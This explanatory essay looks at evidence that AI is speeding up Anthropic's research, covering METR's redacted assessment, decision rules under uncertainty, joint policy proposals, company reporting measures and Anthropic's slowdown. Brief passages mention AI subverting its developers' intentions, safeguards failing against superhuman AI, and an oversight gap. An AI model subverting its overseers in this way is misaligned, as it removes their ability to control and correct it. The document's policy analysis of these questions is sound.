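In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a report on its own survey of AI users, METR (2026) warns that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. In METR's earlier trial, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The trial shows how far people can misjudge their own speed, but it does not show that Anthropic's staff were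 wrong, because it involved much weaker models and less practised users. A new trial would be the best way to find out, but Kwa reports that METR could not run one because programmers now dislike working without AI so much.

The best evidence about the cause may not be public. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence they covered. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up too. That is a serious reason if acceleration is dangerous, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest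 in keeping such information from competitors.

Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access in future for criticising the redactions. Partway through the review, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. In METR's favour, its conclusion was less comfortable than Anthropic's public statement in August, and Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes the finding a little easier to believe. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing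 all of it might not have ended the argument.

### Why the verdicts still differed

In early November, Anthropic said in the filing required before selling shares to the American public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed it. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Anthropic and Cotra could have drawn these different conclusions from much the same figure if Anthropic's best estimate was still slightly below two, as it had been in August.

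The policy's wording supports Cotra's reading in two respects. Anthropic only has to *expect* a doubling, and AI only has to be a *plausible* cause. METR's best guess easily meets the second condition, even if the 80% figure is badly wrong. Cotra's reading is harder to defend on the baseline and the measure.

METR's baseline is an average over nineteen months, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. For example, if a hypothetical index rose by an average of 10 points a year over the baseline period, with 12 points in its best year, and now rises by 20 points a year, its pace is double the average but only 1.67 times the fastest rate. METR warned that a slow spell before late 2025 could exaggerate the acceleration. However, Anthropic's code output began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it. If AI was already speeding up research by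 then, part of the baseline is too fast, and the true acceleration is larger than METR's figure.

Even the date chosen for the change greatly affects the measured acceleration. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses Anthropic's spring analysis of its own index, in which the index's pace rose by a factor of 1.86 or 4.28, depending on where Anthropic placed the break.

The estimate for all developers is only 1.4, perhaps partly because Anthropic's recent progress is less exceptional compared with an industry that had already sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the industry-wide acceleration to April 2024, before nearly all of METR's baseline period. METR offered two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks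 less than its competitors do, in which case its own scores could be the better guide.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of online posts, used the same history to question the cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not, but it doubled in late 2025, and this is visible in the public index. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's could be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

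The finding about computing power does not answer this objection, because a company can change how it trains its models without its total computing power growing any faster. Cotra would presumably reply that an early boost from a new method runs out. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so keeping up a faster pace requires ever more research labour, and Anthropic was not hiring fast enough to supply it. Yet OpenAI seems to have kept up its faster pace after 2024 with much weaker AI to help it. If a change of training method caused Anthropic's acceleration, its progress should continue at the new, faster rate. If AI assistance was the cause, progress should keep accelerating as the assistants improve, unless growing difficulty cancels out their help.

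It is also unclear how much AI has to contribute. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72. In April Anthropic had described the test as an "AI-attributable doubling". If that means AI alone must double the pace, an 80% share would be enough only once the total pace reached 2.25. Cotra's summary can also mean that progress has to double from all causes combined, with AI plausibly the main one. In that case, 1.9 is close enough to 2 that whether it meets the threshold is debatable.

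The largest doubt is whether METR's measure fits the policy, which concerns overall capabilities, while METR's figures cover well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. If overall progress consisted half of such tasks and half of work requiring judgement, and only the first half had doubled its pace, the overall factor would be 1.5. Newsroom America reports that METR's update of 20 November included tasks requiring judgement because they matter for automating AI research. The models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results concern how good the models are, not how quickly they are improving, so they don't rule out faster progress on judgement, but they do mean that nobody can assume it.

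### What a doubling would mean for the researchers

Cotra thinks that if the doubling is real, it implies an even larger speedup in the researchers' own work. Suppose half of the growth in AI capability comes from using more computing power for training and half from finding better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast for the overall rate to double, since ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. If algorithms contribute two-thirds of the growth, algorithmic progress has to become 2.5 times as fast.

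Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up algorithmic progress by a given factor requires multiplying labour by the square of that factor. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra starts with a speedup of 2 to 3 times, which would require researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises this figure to about 10 to account for the easier discoveries running out over several months.

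This agrees well with the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, as Cotra points out, but less well with Kwa's 2.5 for the second quarter. Kwa counted only help with coding, and the models improved over the summer, which could explain some of the difference. Even so, either the help that AI gives researchers grew extraordinarily fast in about half a year, or at least one of the calculations contains a bad assumption. For example, the index may have overstated the acceleration in overall capabilities, in which case the true acceleration would not require researchers to be ten times as fast.

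Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much".

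## How to decide while the question is open

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI before anyone can establish whether a transition is under way. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called this kind of problem the "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, changing it is slow and expensive.

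In 1905, for example, a city could easily have restricted cars, but few people foresaw the smog. By 1965 the smog was well known, but millions of people lived in suburbs that they could not leave without a car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a technology attracts groups with an interest in keeping it, and that these groups obstruct efforts to control it.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can reverse or correct if they turn out to be wrong, rather than trying to forecast better. For example, a company that tries AI in its call centre can easily go back if it has kept its experienced staff, but not if it has dismissed them.

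### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Some decisions cannot wait, and people then have to act on a probability. Suppose a government is considering a measure that would help only if a transition is under way, and let p be the probability that one is. If the government acts and there is no transition, it pays the cost of a false alarm, F. If it does nothing and there is a transition, it pays the cost of a miss, M, which is the harm that the measure would have prevented, less the cost of the measure. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F and the expected cost of doing nothing is pM, so acting is better when

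pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F/(F + M)

The table applies this rule to a sceptic who gives a transition a 10% chance and an enthusiast who gives it 60%.

| Cost of a miss | Act if p is above | Sceptic (10%) | Enthusiast (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 50% | does nothing | acts |
| 4 times a false alarm | 20% | does nothing | acts |
| 20 times a false alarm | 4.8% | acts | acts |

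Two people who disagree about whether the transition has occurred can still support the same measure if missing it would do twenty times as much harm as a false alarm, but if the harms are equal, they have to settle their disagreement or one of them has to give way.

The rule also determines how reliable a warning must be to justify action. Only about 2% of the diplomatic cables that seemed important in 1979 entered the historical record, and a warning that was right so rarely would not justify action even at twenty to one. In the earlier example of a method for detecting acceleration from benchmark scores, 20 of 50 alarms, or 40%, were real. That would justify action at twenty to one but not at one to one.

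Some disagreements are too wide for the rule to settle. By the end of a 2023 debate about AI catastrophe, the median sceptic put its probability at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Under the rule, the concerned participant should support any measure for which a miss would be more than four times as harmful as a false alarm. The sceptic should support it only if a miss would be more than about 830 times as harmful.

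The rule also treats the decision as a single choice between acting and doing nothing, but a government can often start with a small measure. A measure that it can cancel next year usually has a lower F and therefore needs less evidence. Doing nothing can also be irreversible. For example, if a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model while the government waits, nobody can recall all the copies.

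Waiting for better evidence can also be worthwhile. Suppose F is 1, M is 20, and a study will settle the question in a year. If there is a transition, acting a year late still prevents three-quarters of the harm, so the loss from delay is 5. The sceptic's expected loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from acting now and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 from waiting, so the sceptic should wait. The enthusiast's is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 from acting now and 0.6 × 5 = 3 from waiting, so the enthusiast should act now, whereas under the simple rule both should act. If the loss from delay were 10 instead of 5, the sceptic should act now too.

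This reasoning holds only if the study will settle the question in time. People with different assumptions may still disagree after seeing more data. In the detection test by Li and colleagues, an observer of large, infrequent improvements reached a reliable verdict with only about 9% of the expected time left.

People may also disagree about F and M. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for slower progress but also considers the harm delay would do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also fears that authoritarian states would lead in AI if others did not build it. Someone who shares these concerns will consider a false alarm much more harmful than someone who thinks it means only a few months' lost profit.

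### How early a response has to start

A government that decides to act still needs time to pass a law or negotiate a treaty, and faster technology does not speed up these procedures by the same amount. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

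Li and colleagues calculate how early a response would have to start in their model of accelerating AI progress. If every improvement doubles capability, the time left before capability reaches infinity is a random multiple of the current expected doubling time. The multiple averages 4.22 and has a 95% chance of being at least 2.148. A response that takes twelve months therefore has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 12/2.148, or about 5.6 months, to have a 95% chance of being ready in time.

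| Expected doubling time now | Time left, with 95% probability | Average time left |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | at least 25.8 months | 50.6 months |
| 5.6 months | at least 12.0 months | 23.6 months |
| 4.5 months | at least 9.7 months | 19.0 months |
| 2 months | at least 4.3 months | 8.4 months |

At the model's starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, a response that takes twelve months would already be too late to meet the 95% standard, although it would still probably be ready in time. Each doubling takes on average 24% less time than the one before, so a government that started one doubling after the 5.6-month point could count on only about nine months.

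These figures assume that the observer knows how strongly better AI speeds up research, which nobody does. Li and colleagues also try a range of values for this effect that fits a published estimate. With that range, there is about a 26% chance that no explosion ever happens. If one happens, a version of the model without random timing gives a median wait of 17 months and a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years. A government that started early enough for the worst case might therefore have a response ready years before needing it, or never need it. But AI could become dangerous well before the model reaches infinity, which would leave less time than the table suggests.

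### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing on what is happening

People can support the same measure without agreeing on any of these probabilities or costs. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how judges often agree on the result of a case, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on a fundamental principle. For example, two judges might order a landlord to repair a boiler, although one cares most about the tenant's rights and the other about who can repair it most cheaply. Sunstein observes that people who disagree about an abstraction can turn to something more specific.

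People can also agree on an abstraction and disagree about particulars. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) gives the example of freedom of speech, which people can write into a constitution without agreeing on what it protects. Similarly, nearly everyone can accept that "AI should be safe", because it does not commit them to a particular measure.

In November 2025, two groups with very different expectations of AI published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, predicted that AI would radically transform the world within a decade. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expected gradual change, as with electricity or the internet. They thought people would outperform the best AI in many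 jobs for at least 50 years.

The two groups nevertheless agreed on several policies:

- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Independent auditors should regularly evaluate frontier systems during training and at the end of it.
- Governments should protect whistleblowers better and build up enough technical expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
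- Governments should watch for companies making rapid progress in secret.

Their reasons partly differed. Both groups wanted safeguards that would work even if an AI's goals were not what its developers intended. Narayanan and Kapoor thought such safeguards would help manage AI's effects. The *AI 2027* authors thought the safeguards would eventually fail against superhuman AI, so developers would also have to ensure that it had the goals they intended.

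The groups shared many forecasts as well as policy views, so the statement is not a pure example of Sunstein's idea. Both thought AI able to do virtually everything people can would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would be a normal technology until then. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Their agreement on policy might therefore weaken if their forecasts diverged.

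One of the shared forecasts already looks wrong, at least for mathematics. The groups expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an AI model in October 2026. The shared policies did not depend on this forecast, because auditors and whistleblowers are at least as useful when progress is fast.

The agreement also has limits. The groups would have to decide which systems are "critical", and a hospital's drug dispensary is a harder case than a nuclear weapon. They disagree about preparing for distant dangers. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, rejects the view that people should put off preparing for risks until they are more immediate. Most of the shared policies would have fairly small downsides if AI turned out to be normal. The groups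 would find it much harder to agree on measures that would have large downsides in that case, such as a long pause.

### Labels, measurements and dates

People who agree on a policy also have to decide when it will take effect. They can tie its start to a label such as "AGI", a measured quantity or a date.

A label such as "AGI" can cover developments that nobody foresaw, but somebody has to decide whether it applies. OpenAI and Microsoft had a clause that depended on that decision, and they replaced it with a fixed date. A date is easy to check, but it may come years too late if progress speeds up, or too early if progress stalls.

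A rule based on a measured quantity can respond to events, and people can use evidence to argue about the measurement. But measurements are uncertain, so the rule has to specify what happens when the result is unclear. Suppose a law requires extra safety tests once AI progress has doubled in pace, and reviewers estimate a factor of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, as METR did in its main analysis of Anthropic. The tests would not start if the regulator had to prove that the pace had doubled, but they would if the company had to prove that it had not. There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the company when missing a real doubling would be much worse than a false alarm. The law could also phase in the tests as the estimate rises from 1.5 to 2.5, so that the difference between 1.97 and 2.03 would matter little.

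The choice of which quantity to limit also matters. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei has proposed blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve correspondingly. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but it is less closely tied to what people fear, and a fixed limit on it would become less effective as researchers learned to do more with the same amount.

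Lawmakers can tie a rule to both a measurement and fixed dates. The rule could take effect when the measurement reaches a certain level, come up for review on a set date whether or not the measurement has reached that level, and expire after five years unless the legislature renews it. The review would let people replace a measure that had stopped working, such as a saturated benchmark.

### What companies could report

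A rule based on a measured quantity needs reliable data, and AI companies hold most of it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose more than a dozen measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what effects this has. They recommend that governments develop systems for companies to report some of them in confidence, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. They name four promising candidates:

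| Measure | What it could help to show |
|---|---|
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the most important choices |
| Incidents in which AI subverts its developers' intentions | Whether the developers are keeping control |
| How companies divide their computing power | Whether safety research is keeping its share |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing researchers |

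None of these is enough alone. For example, a company might use AI for more of its important decisions because the AI has become more reliable. The same increase would be much more worrying if reviewers were also finding more defects in the AI's research.

Chan and colleagues also want to track what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow the gap by giving researchers more time to check results, or widen it if AI produces code and experiments faster than people can review them. A regulator could respond to a growing gap without first deciding whether a technological transition was under way.

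Chan and colleagues recommend measures that companies could start tracking now, but there is also a case for making some reports compulsory. Companies with the most worrying results have the most reason not to volunteer them, and a company that admits outside reviewers voluntarily can later refuse them. Confidential reporting would reduce the risk that the data would help competitors speed up, but outsiders could not check how the regulator interpreted the data. Companies might also adjust their accounts if a particular figure triggered restrictions, for instance by counting some capabilities research as safety research.

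### Anthropic's attempt to slow down

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced several steps to slow its own work. The main one was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining (the first stage of training) its next model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

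As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also paused model launches and given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and testing, and set a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Lifland quotes the proposed limit as a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

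Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used its model of AI progress to estimate how much time these steps would gain. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. A 14-day wait would gain more if the company applied it to each new model throughout the period of rapid progress. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. All these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

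A waiting period also sets a minimum length for each round of improvement, which by Ord's reasoning rules out a mathematical singularity. Progress could still be too fast for governments to keep up. When Li and colleagues add a three-month delay to their model and use their central estimates, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, AI would go from 100 times to 10,000 times today's capability in about six months.

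The criticism that the pretraining delay gains only days is fair if the aim is to postpone dangerous capabilities. But Anthropic said its main reasons were to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of work on these could matter more than a postponement of two or three days. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have found the steps alarming, although other news may have affected the price.

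In September, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, commenting on earlier slowdowns, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) doubts that AI companies can restrain themselves at all. He points out that Amodei's concerns had not led Anthropic to postpone selling shares to the public. He also rejects Amodei's comparison between METR and bank supervisors, because bank supervisors can rely on serious government penalties.

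Lifland and Amodei disagree about the overall strategy. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, above all with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Yet both support compulsory risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside AI companies, so theirs is an incompletely theorised agreement.

### The case against acting early

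In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that quickly followed. Critics called the signatories naive about China and asked why the industry wanted the government to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. They also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage.

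Capture is possible even if everyone who supports a rule is sincere. If audits and reports cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of it on them, while a company with revenue of $30 million would spend two-thirds. The small company might have to close, leaving the large one with one fewer competitor. Collingridge's dilemma also applies to the regulation. By the time people discover that a rule was unnecessary, established companies and professional auditors may depend on it and resist its repeal.

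Lawmakers can limit this damage by applying the rules only to developers that use very large amounts of computing power, and by letting the rules expire unless the legislature renews them. A waiting period that applied only to frontier models would set back the leaders more than smaller rivals, who could use the time to catch up. However, computing power becomes cheaper, so a threshold that covers three companies today may cover thirty in a few years unless somebody raises it.

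Acting early on weak evidence also has drawbacks, whoever wrote the rules. Repeated false alarms make people less likely to respond to a real one, and restrictions can delay useful products. The harm varies greatly between measures. An unnecessary reporting requirement wastes some staff time at companies, but an unnecessary year-long ban on new models may make patients wait an extra year for a drug that those models would have helped to discover.
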